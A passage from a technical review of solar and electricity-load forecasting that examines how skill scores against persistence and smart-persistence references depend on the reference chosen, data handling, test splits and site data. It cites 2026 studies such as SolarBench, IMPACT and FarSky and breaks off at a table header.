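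| Horizon | Model | Clear wins over weekly persistence (of 30) | Clear wins over selected reference (of 30) | Median MAE gain over weekly persistence | Median MAE gain over selected reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Chronos-Bolt | 23 | 22 | 36.1% | 18.4% |
| 24 hours | Chronos-2 | 23 | 24 | 39.0% | 23.4% |
| 168 hours | Chronos-Bolt | 21 | 14 | 17.3% | 11.9% |
| 168 hours | Chronos-2 | 18 | 15 | 18.7% | 15.3% |

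For day-ahead forecasts, using the selected reference halved Chronos-Bolt's median gain but removed only one of its clear wins, probably because the remaining margins were still large compared with their uncertainty. For week-ahead forecasts, the gains were smaller to begin with, and using the selected reference removed a third of the clear wins.

The effect can be large, as in Tetouan's Zone 3 in the last quarter. Weekly persistence had an MAE of 921.0 in the units of the data, the selected reference 607.4 and Chronos-Bolt 543.8. Chronos-Bolt's gain was therefore 41.0% over weekly persistence and 10.5% over the selected reference. For Chronos-2, the gains were 43.2% and 13.8%.

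The selected reference was sometimes easier to beat than weekly persistence. In Tetouan's Zone 1 in the same quarter, its MAE was 865.8, against 814.0 for weekly persistence. It was worse than weekly persistence in five of the 30 week-ahead cases and two of the 30 day-ahead cases. The best reference over one six-week period may not be the best over the next. In the week-ahead forecasts, changing the reference made eight of Chronos-Bolt's clear wins unclear and turned one unclear result into a clear win.

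One Portuguese meter is an extreme case of a near-zero reference error. In 99.4% of its hours in 2014, the reading exactly equalled the one from a week before, so the models' percentage gains over weekly persistence could be hugely negative or undefined. ChandraMohan kept the meter in the counts because it was chosen before any test errors were seen, but discussed it separately and left undefined ratios out of the medians.

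ChandraMohan also trained two conventional models on each series, a ridge regression and a set of decision trees. The model that did better on validation data had a lower MAE than the selected reference in only seven of 30 day-ahead cases and four of 30 week-ahead cases. ChandraMohan gives this result little weight because the training was limited, and does not conclude that the Chronos models beat well-trained local ones.

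ChandraMohan calls the results exploratory, for several reasons:

- The 60 cases come from eight series, some of them closely related.
- Forecasts issued an hour apart overlap heavily, and a test window contains only about five independent weeks.
- The last quarter, which includes both Tetouan examples, repeats a pilot test whose results ChandraMohan had seen before designing the study.
- The Chronos models may have seen the Portuguese data during pretraining.
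- The intervals do not allow for the number of comparisons.

These limits make the exact counts a poor guide to other load series, but they don't affect the calculation that gave the same forecast a skill score of 41.0% or 10.5%, depending on the reference.

The study tested forecasts of the next 24 and 168 hours, and none of its reference forecasts repeated the last reading. It therefore provides no evidence on whether a one-hour lag is hard to beat.

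Two models keep the same ranking on a given series whichever reference is used, because both errors are divided by the same number. ChandraMohan cites Lago and colleagues, who made this point about electricity price forecasts. The reference matters when readers want to know whether even the best model was worth building.

### Night hours and missing readings

Two studies that use the same reference can still get different scores if they prepare the data differently. In *An AI-Based Decision-Support Pipeline for Day-Ahead Photovoltaic Forecasting*, Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026) forecast the hourly output of a small solar array at a charging station in Southampton. Their combination of five models, when trained only on earlier data, had an RMSE of 11.68% of capacity over all hours and 18.09% over daylight hours.

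Night hours lower the RMSE because both the forecast and the output are close to zero. If the model and the reference are both exact at night, including those hours does not change the skill score, because both errors fall by the same factor. Comparing the model's all-hours error with the reference's daylight error, however, overstates the skill. Dehghan and colleagues' reference had a daylight RMSE of 18.63%, and the model's skill against it was 2.9%. Using the model's all-hours error in that comparison would give 37%.

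Including night hours raises a score whose reference forecast ignores the time of day. R², for example, equals the MSE skill over a constant forecast of the test period's average, which is badly wrong every night. Dehghan and colleagues' R² was 0.704 over all hours and 0.506 in daylight. Hamill and Juras' warning about pooling places with different climates also applies to pooling day and night.

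Missing readings can also distort the reference. The Southampton record lacked 9.25% of its hours. Where a reading was missing, Dehghan and colleagues had persistence use the last reading from the same hour within the previous week, or a long-run average if there was none. Storing missing daylight values as zeros and letting persistence copy them would have made the reference look much worse than it was. When they scored only hours with a real reading from 24 hours before, the skill fell from 2.9% to 2.2%.

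A model that needs a longer history may have fewer hours available for scoring. Suwandee and Suwanwimolkul recalculate smart persistence on the same samples used for each method, so differences in weather between samples are not mistaken for skill.

### Late data, hourly averages and clock errors

Readings often reach a forecaster late, and the delay has to be the same for the model and the reference. At the South American sites studied by Marchesoni-Acland and Alonso-Suárez, forecasting one hour ahead by averaging recent clear-sky index values had a skill of 6% over repeating the last value. If only the reference received its readings an hour late, its error would rise to the two-hour figure of 36.5%, and the averaging method would appear to have a skill of 21%.

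Dehghan and colleagues' comparison instead favoured persistence, as they acknowledge. Their persistence forecasts could use the previous day's output throughout the test period, while their neural network was given no output from after its training period.

Smart persistence also gives wrong forecasts if a researcher combines an hourly average with an instantaneous clear-sky value. On the cloudless equinox day from the section on solar persistence, irradiance averages 100 W/m² between 06:00 and 07:00 and 292 W/m² between 07:00 and 08:00. The instantaneous clear-sky values at the end of those hours are 198 and 383 W/m². Dividing 100 by 198 gives a clear-sky index of 0.50, even though the sky is clear. Multiplying that index by 383 gives a forecast of 193 W/m² for the next hour, about 100 too low. With hourly averages throughout, the index is 1 and the forecast is exact. Almost any trained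 model would look skilful in the morning when compared with the mismatched reference.

Holmgren, Lorenzo and colleagues describe a similar problem with weather-model data in *Benchmark Solar Power Forecasts*. When they calculated plant power from three-hourly irradiance and interpolated it to hourly values, the result was far too high around sunrise and sunset.

Clock errors can reduce the accuracy of a reference forecast more than that of a trained model. The Southampton output appeared to be an hour out of step with the weather data. Shifting it by an hour raised the daylight R² of a simple irradiance formula from 0.42 to 0.60 but made the trained models slightly worse. Dehghan and colleagues explain that their models could learn to allow for a constant offset, whereas the formula had no parameters to adjust. Smart persistence has no adjustable parameters either, so a misaligned clock could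 increase a model's apparent skill over it.

### References that use the target day's weather

Dehghan and colleagues call their main reference smart persistence, but unlike the usual kind, it divides the previous day's output by that day's irradiance on the panels and multiplies the result by the target day's irradiance. If the array produced 900 W at noon yesterday under 600 W/m², and today's noon irradiance is 300 W/m², the reference forecasts 450 W for noon today. This calculation uses today's irradiance, which a real forecaster would not have known yesterday.

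Ordinary smart persistence would use clear-sky irradiance for both days and forecast about 900 W. The altered version is harder to beat because it already includes the change in cloud that a day-ahead model has to predict. Measured against another simple reference in the study, which had an RMSE of 22.28%, the trained models would have had a skill of 19% instead of 2.9%.

The trained models also used weather data compiled after the event, so neither figure shows what an operator would achieve. When Dehghan and colleagues replaced these data with forecasts made 24 hours ahead, the models' RMSE rose by 4.2%, but their skill remained positive.

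The way they split the data mattered more than any of this. When they drew test days at random from the whole record, the models could learn from days after the ones they were forecasting, and their skill was 31.2%. When the models trained only on earlier data, their skill was 2.9%, with a 95% interval from −6.3% to 11.4%. The reference's error was nearly the same in both tests (18.07% and 18.63%), while the models' error rose from 12.42% to 18.09%. The two tests also covered different seasons, so the order of the data may not explain the whole gap. Khan and colleagues note more generally that reported gains shrink when researchers compare methods on the same data under the same rules.

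### The Solar Forecast Arbiter's benchmarks

The Solar Forecast Arbiter addresses many of these problems by calculating references itself. Its *Benchmark Forecasts* lists raw persistence and clear-sky-index persistence among the built-in options. The platform issues persistence forecasts 5, 15 and 60 minutes ahead and one day ahead for its public reference sites.

Each persistence forecast averages the latest readings over a window as long as the period it covers, up to one hour. For instance, a 15-minute forecast uses the last 15 minutes of data. The clear-sky version averages the clear-sky index over the whole interval, which avoids a mismatch between averages and instantaneous values.

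For net load, which the Arbiter defines as electricity demand minus the output of customers' own solar panels, users can also choose weekly persistence.

The platform also offers references based on US government weather models. For most of them it converts forecast cloud cover into irradiance. Holmgren and colleagues give the formula as

irradiance = [0.35 + 0.65 × (1 − cloud cover)] × clear-sky irradiance

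A reference forecast that converts predicted cloud cover to irradiance gives 439 W/m² when half the sky is covered and the clear-sky value is 650 W/m². Comparing a new model with such references shows whether it improves on free weather forecasts, which matters more at longer horizons than whether it improves on persistence.

The Arbiter's designers wanted benchmarks that were free or easy to implement, available throughout the United States and acceptable to users. Holmgren and colleagues found that people disagreed about what "easily implemented" meant. Some took it to mean repeating a measured value, while a researcher with a supercomputer might include a full weather model. One suggestion was that a researcher should be able to download and run the code within 30 minutes.

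The platform lets users choose any built-in benchmark or upload their own, such as an older version of their model or the forecast they currently buy. A grid operator deciding whether to change supplier needs a comparison with its current forecast, but the resulting skill score is meaningless to anyone else.

### Two one-hour benchmarks without last-value persistence

Two large 2026 comparisons report errors for forecasts one hour ahead but leave out the persistence forecast, which repeats the last reading. Za'ter and Hodge (2026), in *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, tested ten models on solar, wind and load data from the Texas grid. Their baselines were an LSTM and a CNN, both conventional neural networks. The table gives the MAE for 60-minute forecasts as a percentage of each series' peak.

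| Model | Solar | Load |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM, the best foundation model | 2.13 | 1.01 |
| LSTM | 3.12 | 1.48 |
| CNN | 3.19 | 1.58 |

After training on the Texas data, TimesFM had about a third less error than the two baselines. Za'ter and Hodge describe the best solar and wind errors as nearly half those of the baselines, but their own figures show a smaller improvement.

In *R2Energy*, Sheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used hourly data from 902 Chinese wind and solar stations. Their simple baselines were the output at the same hour yesterday and a physical formula that converts weather into power, and they measured skill against the formula. The table shows MAE as a percentage of capacity for solar forecasts one hour ahead.

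| Province | Physical formula | Same hour yesterday | Best neural network | Skill over physical formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anhui | 12.83 | 13.18 | 5.27 | 59% |
| Shanxi | 17.60 | 15.45 | 5.33 | 70% |
| Guangxi | 11.66 | 12.74 | 5.54 | 52% |

Unlike either baseline, the networks used the station's latest output. In Anhui, the best network's error fell from 8.44% a day ahead to 5.27% an hour ahead, while the baselines' errors hardly changed. Since the networks received the weather for the target hours at both horizons, most of the improvement probably came from the more recent reading. Last-value persistence would use that reading too, so it is unclear from these results how much of the 59% it would achieve on its own.

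The weather input is another reason for caution. Sheng and colleagues used a reconstruction of the actual weather instead of a forecast, to test the models separately from errors in weather prediction. Even if a model beat persistence in this test, that would not show it could do so in live use, where the weather has to be forecast.

Their results also show why a neural network is an unreliable yardstick. The LSTM in Anhui had an average MAE of 21.70% an hour ahead, worse than copying yesterday's values, and its error varied widely between training runs. A persistence forecast needs no training, so it avoids this variation. A researcher who compared the best network only with this LSTM would report an improvement of 76%.

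Both studies support comparisons between trained models, and *R2Energy* shows that the best networks beat yesterday's output. Neither shows that any model beats persistence an hour ahead. Za'ter and Hodge's load error of 1.01% would be about half that of persistence if the load changed by an average of 2% of its peak in an hour, but larger than that of persistence if it changed by 0.8%. Their data are public, so anyone could settle the question for load by calculating that average, without training a model.

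## Trained solar forecasters compared with persistence

Four studies from August to October 2026 score trained solar models against persistence at horizons of up to two hours. *SolarBench* is the broadest, with sky photographs, satellite images and measurements from 11 sites in seven countries. It reports detailed scores for eight of those sites. *GateFormer* (Hamlyn, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tests a sky-camera model at three sites. *IMPACT* (Katiyar, Feng and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the output of a 205 MW plant, and *FarSky* covers a research station near Almería in southern Spain.

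All four studies use smart persistence as the reference. It already accounts for the sun's movement, so a model cannot beat it by predicting that movement alone. In each study, at least one trained model did worse than the reference.

| Study | Horizon | RMSE skill of the best model | RMSE skill of the worst trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SolarBench*, median of 8 sites | 10 to 120 minutes | 14% to 17% | −52% (at 120 minutes) |
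| Hamlyn and colleagues, 3 sites | 6, 15 or 30 minutes | 23% to 29% | −8% (at 30 minutes) |
| Katiyar and colleagues, 1 plant | 10 to 110 minutes, averaged | 16% | −7% |
| *FarSky*, 2 test sets | 1 to 15 minutes, averaged | 24% and 32% | −21% and −29% |

The references still differ in detail. *SolarBench* limits the clear-sky index to between 0.05 and 1.5. Hamlyn and colleagues set no upper limit and included forecasts for any moment with more than 10 W/m² of irradiance, so their reference is more prone to the large errors that smart persistence makes just after sunrise. At the observatory in Golden, Colorado, which both studies include, smart persistence had a 30-minute RMSE of 162 W/m² in the GateFormer test and 146 W/m² in *SolarBench*. The two tests also used different years and averaging, so sunrise errors may explain little of the difference. But if sunrise errors raised the reference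 RMSE by only 5%, GateFormer's skill at Golden would be 19% without them, rather than 23%.

### Past measurements alone

*SolarBench* compares four trained models. The simplest is a small neural network that receives only four irradiance readings from the previous 15 minutes. SUNSET also uses sky photographs, and OmniVision adds sky photographs and satellite images. The fourth, a vision transformer, cuts each sky photograph into patches and learns how the patches relate to one another and to the irradiance readings. The table gives the median RMSE skill across the eight sites.

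| Horizon | Measurements only | SUNSET | OmniVision | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3% | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| 30 minutes | −6% | 13% | 11% | 14% |
| 60 minutes | −21% | 12% | 5% | 14% |
| 90 minutes | −39% | 11% | 9% | 15% |
| 120 minutes | −52% | 13% | 13% | 16% |

*SolarBench* puts the image-based models' median skill at roughly 10% to 20%, and attributes the collapse of the measurement-only network to its lack of images. But the network also lacks the position of the sun, which smart persistence has. On the cloudless equinox day from the section on solar persistence, irradiance is 542 W/m² at both 09:00 and 15:00, but 663 W/m² at 10:00 and 383 W/m² at 16:00. Four readings can show whether irradiance is rising or falling on a clear day, but not reliably when clouds are passing.

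Models that use only measurements do better when their inputs include the irradiance expected under a clear sky. Hamlyn and colleagues trained a version of GateFormer without photographs, using four past irradiance readings, the time and clear-sky values. At Golden it had an RMSE of 143 W/m² at 30 minutes, a skill of 12%. Marchesoni-Acland and Alonso-Suárez obtained a similar skill of 10% an hour ahead in South America with a regression on the last five clear-sky index values. The −21% in the table therefore understates the skill that models using only past measurements can reach at one hour.

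A large plant also takes measurements at more than one point. The plant in Katiyar and colleagues' study has 112 inverters, which convert the panels' direct current for the grid. A cloud edge reaches some of them before others. When output became uneven across the inverters, the plant's total output tended to become volatile about 20 minutes later. When many inverters were already losing power, a plant-wide drop tended to follow in about 10 minutes. IMPACT uses both signals, along with the plant's history, the sun's position and readings from local weather stations. It predicts a correction to smart persistence instead of a power level, so it can match smart persistence by predicting a correction of zero.

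Katiyar and colleagues report skill by horizon only for probabilistic forecasts, scored by CRPS. The table shows IMPACT and four of its 14 baselines.

| Horizon | IMPACT | XGBoost (decision trees) | LSTM | PatchTST (a transformer) | Smart persistence with recalibrated ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 17% | −24% | −52% | −105% | 6% |
| 20 minutes | 22% | 5% | −8% | −41% | 8% |
| 60 minutes | 32% | 27% | 21% | 3% | 11% |
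| 110 minutes | 33% | 31% | 18% | 0% | 12% |

At 10 minutes, all 13 trained baselines scored below zero. By 60 minutes, 11 of them were above it.

Part of this skill comes from a weak reference, as the last column shows. The reference is smart persistence with uncalibrated ranges, whereas every model in the table had its ranges adjusted to recent errors. That adjustment alone gave smart persistence a skill of 11% at 60 minutes. Against the adjusted version, IMPACT's skill falls from 32% to about 23% at 60 minutes, and from 17% to about 12% at 10 minutes.

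For single-valued forecasts, IMPACT's RMSE skill averaged 16% over all horizons. XGBoost reached 11%, the LSTM 3%, and four of the 13 trained baselines were worse than smart persistence.

Most of IMPACT's probabilistic skill comes from the plant's own recent record. With only eight hours of plant-level history, its skill was 27%. Adding the inverter patterns raised it to 29%, the sun's position and the two early-warning signals to 33%, and the weather stations to 35%. These scores are from a test with fewer probability levels, which raises them all.

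### What a sky camera adds

Unlike a sensor, a camera shows a cloud before its shadow arrives. The warning time depends on the cloud's height and speed. Suppose a camera gives usable images down to 70 degrees from the vertical. A cloud 1.5 km up then comes into view about 4 km away and, at 10 metres per second, arrives in seven minutes. At the same speed, a cloud 6 km up comes into view 16 km away and takes 27 minutes. A cloud that will cover the sun in an hour is 36 km away, well outside the camera's view.

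Hamlyn and colleagues ran a test without photographs to measure the camera's contribution. At Golden, adding the photographs cut the 30-minute RMSE from 143 to 125 W/m² and raised the skill from 12% to 23%, so about half of GateFormer's improvement over smart persistence required no camera. GateFormer's skill was 26% for forecasts 15 minutes ahead at Chilbolton in southern England and 29% for forecasts 6 minutes ahead at an observatory near Paris. These horizons are shorter than Golden's because the cameras at those two sites took pictures more often and the model always forecasts three pictures ahead.

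The comparison in *SolarBench* is harder to interpret because sky photographs show the sun's position as well as the clouds, and the measurement-only network was not given the sun's position as an input. The gap of 35 percentage points between that network and the vision transformer at 60 minutes therefore combines the effect of cloud information with the effect of information about the time of day.

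The transformer's steady skill from 30 to 120 minutes is also puzzling because few of the clouds that matter two hours ahead are within the camera's view. The photographs may instead help by showing the kind of sky. The last reading is a good guide under an unbroken cloud layer, but a forecast closer to the average is safer under patchy cloud. A forecaster can get part of that benefit without a camera by combining persistence with climatology, but none of the four studies uses that combination as a reference. Such combinations beat smart persistence by 3.6% an hour ahead at Ajaccio and by 6.3% in South America. Against references that much stronger, the transformer's 14% skill at 60 minutes would fall to between 8% and 11%.

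A camera alone is not enough to beat smart persistence when the sky is clear. FarSky generates short videos of the future sky and estimates irradiance from them, without any irradiance reading. Persistence starts from the measured value, whereas FarSky's estimate had an RMSE of 26 W/m² on one of the test sets even when made from a photograph of the present sky. During detected clear-sky periods, FarSky had an RMSE of 13 W/m² against 10 for smart persistence, a skill of −44%, and its MAE was three times as large (8.0 against 2.6 W/m²). These errors are too small to matter much to an operator. Substituting smart persistence in those periods lowered the MAE over the whole test set by 2 to 5 W/m² and hardly changed the RMSE.

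### One hour ahead at eight sites

The next table gives the 60-minute results from *SolarBench* by site. The persistence error is the RMSE divided by the root mean square of the observed irradiance. This divisor is larger than the average irradiance, so the figures look lower than the percentages in earlier sections. The last column is calculated from the published MAEs.

| Site | Years of data | Persistence error | SUNSET skill | OmniVision skill | Transformer skill | Transformer skill by MAE |
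|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akwatia, Ghana | 0.5 | 0.385 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 9.7% | −1.4% |
| Hong Kong | 0.9 | 0.335 | 17.7% | 7.0% | 15.7% | 0.9% |
| Golden, USA | 2.9 | 0.326 | 15.1% | 12.7% | 19.8% | 9.7% |
| Puy de Dôme, France | 7.7 | 0.294 | 14.1% | 10.5% | 13.4% | −3.8% |
| Sankt Augustin, Germany | 2.0 | 0.288 | 10.7% | 0.4% | 13.5% | 2.0% |
| Paris, France | 8.0 | 0.259 | 16.8% | 13.8% | 15.1% | −3.5% |
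| Kologo, Ghana | 0.5 | 0.254 | 8.9% | −2.4% | 5.5% | −1.0% |
| Nottingham, UK | 1.0 | 0.192 | −10.0% | −24.1% | 14.3% | 0.2% |

The transformer had a lower RMSE than smart persistence at every site. Its MAE was lower at four sites and higher at four, and the difference exceeded 4% only at Golden. Its typical error an hour ahead was about the same size as persistence's, and its advantage came from avoiding some of the largest errors.

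The training objective is probably one reason. *SolarBench* trained every network to minimise squared error. Katiyar and colleagues trained IMPACT to make probabilistic forecasts and scored the median, which minimises expected absolute error. IMPACT's MAE was 22% lower than smart persistence's, and its RMSE was 16% lower. The last column therefore does not show that persistence is unbeatable on MAE, the relevant measure for an operator who cares about the typical error.

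Across sites, the trained models' errors closely followed the errors of persistence forecasts, but had only a weak and inconsistent relation to a common index of how much irradiance fluctuates. A plant owner can therefore use persistence to judge how difficult a new site will be to forecast before training a model.

*SolarBench* labelled up to 1,000 test cases per site by sky condition, judging by eye from only the photographs taken before each forecast. Persistence had its lowest errors under clear skies and thin cloud, larger ones under thick cloud and usually its largest under patchy cloud, though at Nottingham the errors were larger under thick cloud. At Kologo, thick cloud was relatively easy to forecast 10 minutes ahead but caused some of the largest errors of any site at 120 minutes, so an overcast sky there often did not last.

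*FarSky* found that models outperformed smart persistence most under scattered cloud, where persistence is weakest. IMPACT's probabilistic skill was instead highest under clear skies (34%), followed by variable (26%) and overcast skies (20%). Its reference forecast had uncalibrated ranges, and ranges that are too wide would worsen the reference's score most when actual output hardly varies.

### Ramps

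*SolarBench* also measures the share of ramps each model catches. A ramp is a change of more than 0.1 in the clear-sky index within five minutes. A forecast catches a ramp only if it predicts one in the same five minutes and the same direction, with a change in irradiance within 30% of the actual change. At a 60-minute horizon, the median share caught was 6% for both persistence and OmniVision, 3% for the measurement-only network, 2% for SUNSET and 1% for the transformer. The transformer had the best median RMSE skill but caught the fewest ramps, because forecasts that minimise squared error tend to be smooth.

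Persistence did not predict these ramps either. It repeats the fluctuations of an hour earlier, and some of those happen to coincide with new ones. Ramps occur in 10% to 24% of the test cases, depending on the site. If the share is 16% and half of the ramps are upward, a record shifted an hour later would match a ramp's direction by chance about 8% of the time, and the size requirement would lower that further. Persistence's score of 6% is about what chance would produce. The score also ignores false alarms, of which persistence must produce many.

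Some site results are based on very few events. OmniVision beat persistence in Hong Kong at 60 minutes by 11.9% to 2.4%. Those percentages would result if OmniVision caught five of 42 ramps and persistence caught one.

*FarSky* reports much higher figures, with 84% of ramps caught on one test set and 81% on the other, but its test is far more lenient. It allows a timing error of three minutes either way, ignores the size of the change, and counts a ramp as predicted if it appears in any one of four simulated futures. About half of FarSky's ramp warnings on the first set were false alarms. Under the same rules, a transformer that predicts irradiance directly caught fewer than 1% of ramps, although its RMSE skill was 21%. The ramp comparison leaves out persistence, so it does not show how much of the 84% a delayed copy would have achieved.

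### Satellite images

Satellite images cover the distances that a camera misses. OmniVision's images span 256 km, enough to show a cloud more than three hours away at 10 metres per second. But new images arrive only every 5 to 15 minutes, and a single pixel can be several kilometres across, so the images are least useful for the first few minutes of a forecast.

OmniVision did not consistently beat the models that used only a sky camera, but it had the best skill at Golden at 90 and 120 minutes (21% and 22%) and at Kologo at 120 minutes (14%). This fits the idea that satellite images help at longer horizons than sky cameras do. *SolarBench* concludes that learning from raw satellite images and merging them with sky photographs are still unsolved problems.

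A simpler use of satellite data has worked better. Adding only the average image brightness to Marchesoni-Acland and Alonso-Suárez's regression raised its hour-ahead skill from 10% to 23%. No image-based model in *SolarBench* reached 23% at 60 minutes at any site, although the locations and data differ. OmniVision's weak result at one hour is therefore probably due more to how the network uses the images than to what they contain.

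Rodríguez-Benítez, Arbizu-Barrena and colleagues (2020), in *A short-term solar radiation forecasting system for the Iberian Peninsula. Part 1*, compared smart persistence with three other methods at Madrid, Seville, Jaén and Lisbon over two years. One tracked clouds between successive satellite images and moved them forward along the estimated flow. Another was a weather model, and the third used the weather model's winds to move the clouds seen by the satellite. Smart persistence was best at the first horizons, then the two satellite-based methods, and then the weather model towards the end of the six-hour forecast. Lauret and colleagues later found the same order at their eight European sites.

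### Why weather models add little in the first hour

In the Iberian comparison, the weather model became more accurate than the satellite-based methods between one and three hours ahead for horizontal irradiance. For the direct beam from the sun, which concentrating solar plants depend on, this happened between three and five hours ahead.

Much of the delay came from how the model was run. Rodríguez-Benítez and colleagues started it at midnight, 06:00 and 12:00 UTC and discarded the first six hours of each run, while the simulated atmosphere settled. A forecast for 11:00 therefore came from the run started 11 hours earlier, at midnight, whereas a smart persistence forecast made at 10:00 used the 10:00 reading. The model also divided the region into cells 5 km across, so it could simulate an approaching front but not place an individual cloud over a sensor. The researchers deliberately left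 its output uncorrected, which made its errors larger than an operational service's would have been.

Every method's accuracy still depended on the weather. Three hours ahead, errors for horizontal irradiance ranged from about 10% of the average under high pressure to about 80% under low pressure. All four methods did poorly at Lisbon. The researchers attributed this to clouds that form with the sea breeze, which don't appear in the last reading or an earlier satellite image if they haven't formed yet.

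None of the four 2026 studies tested weather-model forecasts as an input, although *SolarBench* supplies them for future work. The evidence about their value in the first hour is therefore older than the evidence about cameras.

### What the older literature found

*A Meta-Analysis of Solar Forecasting Based on Skill Score* (Nguyen and Müsgens, 2022) collected 4,687 skill scores from 188 papers. It used regressions to estimate how each input relates to skill, holding the reference, climate, type of model and other features constant. The table gives the estimated differences in RMSE skill, in percentage points.

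| Input | Up to 1 hour ahead | 1 to 6 hours | More than 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past solar measurements | +5.7 | +8.2 | −6.4 |
| Data from neighbouring sites | +3.6 | +3.9 | −5.5 |
| Local weather measurements | −0.4 | +9.1 | +5.1 |
| Weather-model forecasts | −9.0 | −2.3 | +11.6 |

A well-trained model can ignore a useless input, so the −9.0 may reflect weaker methods or older data in the papers that used weather models for such short horizons, rather than harm from adding a weather forecast. The regression also explained only 21% of the variation in skill within the first hour. Still, the change from −9.0 to +11.6 agrees with the Iberian results, and Nguyen and Müsgens give a similar explanation, that weather models usually update only every 6 to 12 hours.

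The choice of reference forecast affected reported skill more than most inputs did. For forecasts up to an hour ahead, papers that used smart persistence reported skills 11 points higher than papers that used the climatology-persistence combination, and those that used raw persistence reported skills 16 points higher. From one to six hours ahead, the differences were 27 points for smart persistence and 52 points for raw persistence.

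Cameras improve forecasts in the first half hour, at least at Golden. When Hamlyn and colleagues removed the photographs from a model and retrained it on otherwise the same data, its skill halved. Nguyen and Müsgens found that image-based models had only 1.2 points more skill than ordinary time-series methods within the first hour, well within the margin of error. However, their regression had to compare papers that used different sites and test days.

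In the older literature, skill also grew by about 17 points as the horizon lengthened from 10 to 60 minutes. IMPACT's probabilistic skill rose similarly. In *SolarBench*, however, the transformer's skill fell slightly over that range, so skill does not always rise with the horizon.

### From one site to several

A design that works at one site may fail at another, even after retraining on local data. SUNSET's skill at 10 minutes was 22% in Paris, close to the 23% that Suwandee and Suwanwimolkul found for an observatory near the city. In Nottingham, its skill was 1% at 10 minutes and −17% at 30 minutes. SkyGPT, a video-generating model developed for a small array in California, did worse than smart persistence on both Almería test sets, although the researchers there had to adapt its code and may not have achieved its best performance.

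Lack of data is the most likely cause of many of these failures. The three image-based models in *SolarBench* have 120 scores, one for each model, site and horizon, and 18 are negative. All 18 come from Akwatia, Kologo and Nottingham, which have fewer than 100,000 samples each, while the other five sites each have more than 220,000. In a separate experiment with 1 to 24 months of training data, the transformer typically needed about six months to match smart persistence and about a year to beat it consistently.

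*SolarBench* adds that models need more data at sites where persistence is accurate, such as Paris and Sankt Augustin, than at sites such as Hong Kong and Kologo. But at a 60-minute horizon, persistence was slightly more accurate at Kologo than at Paris or Sankt Augustin, so something else must also affect how much data a model needs.

A model's lead over its rivals may also shrink when the site or test data change. Hamlyn and colleagues chose GateFormer's settings on data from Golden and kept them at the other sites. GateFormer's lead over an earlier sky-image transformer was 8 points of skill at Golden, 2 at Chilbolton and 1 near Paris. The shorter horizons at the last two sites may explain some of the drop. At Almería, changing only the test days and the camera station reduced FarSky's skill from 32% to 24% and its lead over the direct transformer from 11 points to 3.

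The choice of test days may also make the models look more accurate than they are. Three of the studies took test days from throughout the record, so the models could train on the days just before and after. FarSky also used hand-picked test days and left out days that were almost entirely clear. Only Katiyar and colleagues trained on earlier years and tested on the following one, as an operator would have to.

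For a new site with at least a year of data, it is therefore more reasonable to expect a trained model to improve RMSE over smart persistence by 10% to 15% an hour ahead than by the 20% to 30% in the single-site and short-horizon results. *SolarBench* tested only models published by 2023, so newer designs may do better. An operator with less than six months of data may be better off keeping smart persistence.

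Data from other sites can shorten that wait. *SolarBench* trained the transformer on irradiance from up to six sites, then continued training it on the output of a 30 kW rooftop array at Stanford and a 3.3 MW plant in Queensland. The transformer reached about the same skill with less than half the local data as a model trained on the full local record. Adding more source sites improved the results.

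## Electricity load: from national grids to single homes

Load forecasters have no clear-sky formula, but they can estimate from earlier weeks how much load usually changes between, say, 17:00 and 18:00. A forecast that repeats the last hour's load is harder to beat when more of the coming change is random. The random share depends mainly on how many customers the meter covers, because the timing of individual ovens and washing machines averages out across a large group.

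### From one home to ten thousand

Suppose the load in every home rises by 0.05 kW over the next hour, which a forecaster can predict from past weeks. Each home also has a random change of its own, with a standard deviation of 0.8 kW. For a single home, persistence has an RMSE of √(0.8² + 0.05²) = 0.802 kW. Adding the predictable 0.05 kW to the last reading reduces the RMSE by 0.2%, to 0.800 kW.

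Averaging the load of N homes divides the random part by √N but leaves the part the homes share unchanged. For 10,000 homes, the random change in the average load is only 0.008 kW, and the same correction reduces the RMSE by 84%.

| Homes | Persistence RMSE (kW per home) | RMSE with the known change added | Reduction | RMSE with last week's change added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.802 | 0.800 | 0.2% | 1.131 |
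| 10 | 0.258 | 0.253 | 1.9% | 0.358 |
| 100 | 0.094 | 0.080 | 15% | 0.113 |
| 1,000 | 0.056 | 0.025 | 55% | 0.036 |
| 10,000 | 0.051 | 0.008 | 84% | 0.011 |

The last column is for a forecaster who doesn't know the usual change and copies it from the same hour last week:

y(t) + [y(t + 1 − 168) − y(t − 168)]

This works well for the invented town from the first section. Last Monday its load rose from 61 MW at 16:00 to 70 MW at 17:00. Adding that 9 MW to this Monday's 63 MW gives a forecast of 72 MW for 17:00, which is 1 MW too high, while the persistence forecast is 8 MW too low. Over the three hours to 19:00, the average error is 1.7 MW, compared with 6 MW for persistence.

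For a single home, the same method adds last week's random change to this week's. In the example, its RMSE is 41% higher than persistence's for one home but 78% lower for 10,000 homes. The two methods have equal RMSE at 256 homes, where the random change in the average load is 0.05 kW. Averaging the change over several past weeks would make them equal at a smaller number of homes.

The random change of 0.8 kW is probably too large for a typical home. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Short-Term Household Electricity Load Forecasting* (Meyer, Zapata Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) reports that 254 homes in and around Edinburgh used an average of 0.37 kWh an hour, with a standard deviation of 0.44 kWh. If the hourly autocorrelation is 0.5, the typical change from one hour to the next is also 0.44 kWh, and the break-even point falls to about 77 homes.

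The example also ignores the tendency of a home's load to return to its average, as when a washing machine finishes its cycle and the load drops. With an autocorrelation of 0.5, the best weighted average of the last reading and the mean has an RMSE 13% below that of persistence, so forecasts for a single home can improve on persistence by more than the table suggests.

The table overstates the reduction for large groups because unexpected changes in load, like daily habits, are partly shared between homes. A sudden cold spell or a televised football match can change the load in every home at once. If such events add a shared random change of 0.02 kW, the reduction for 10,000 homes falls from 84% to 60%. Pooling more homes can't reduce the remaining error below 0.02 kW.

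### Grid load within the hour

Persistence becomes harder to beat as the horizon shortens, even for a large grid. Over a few minutes, the usual change is roughly proportional to the horizon. Independent random changes partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of time. In the example with 10,000 homes, removing the usual change gives these reductions in RMSE:

| Horizon | Reduction from persistence |
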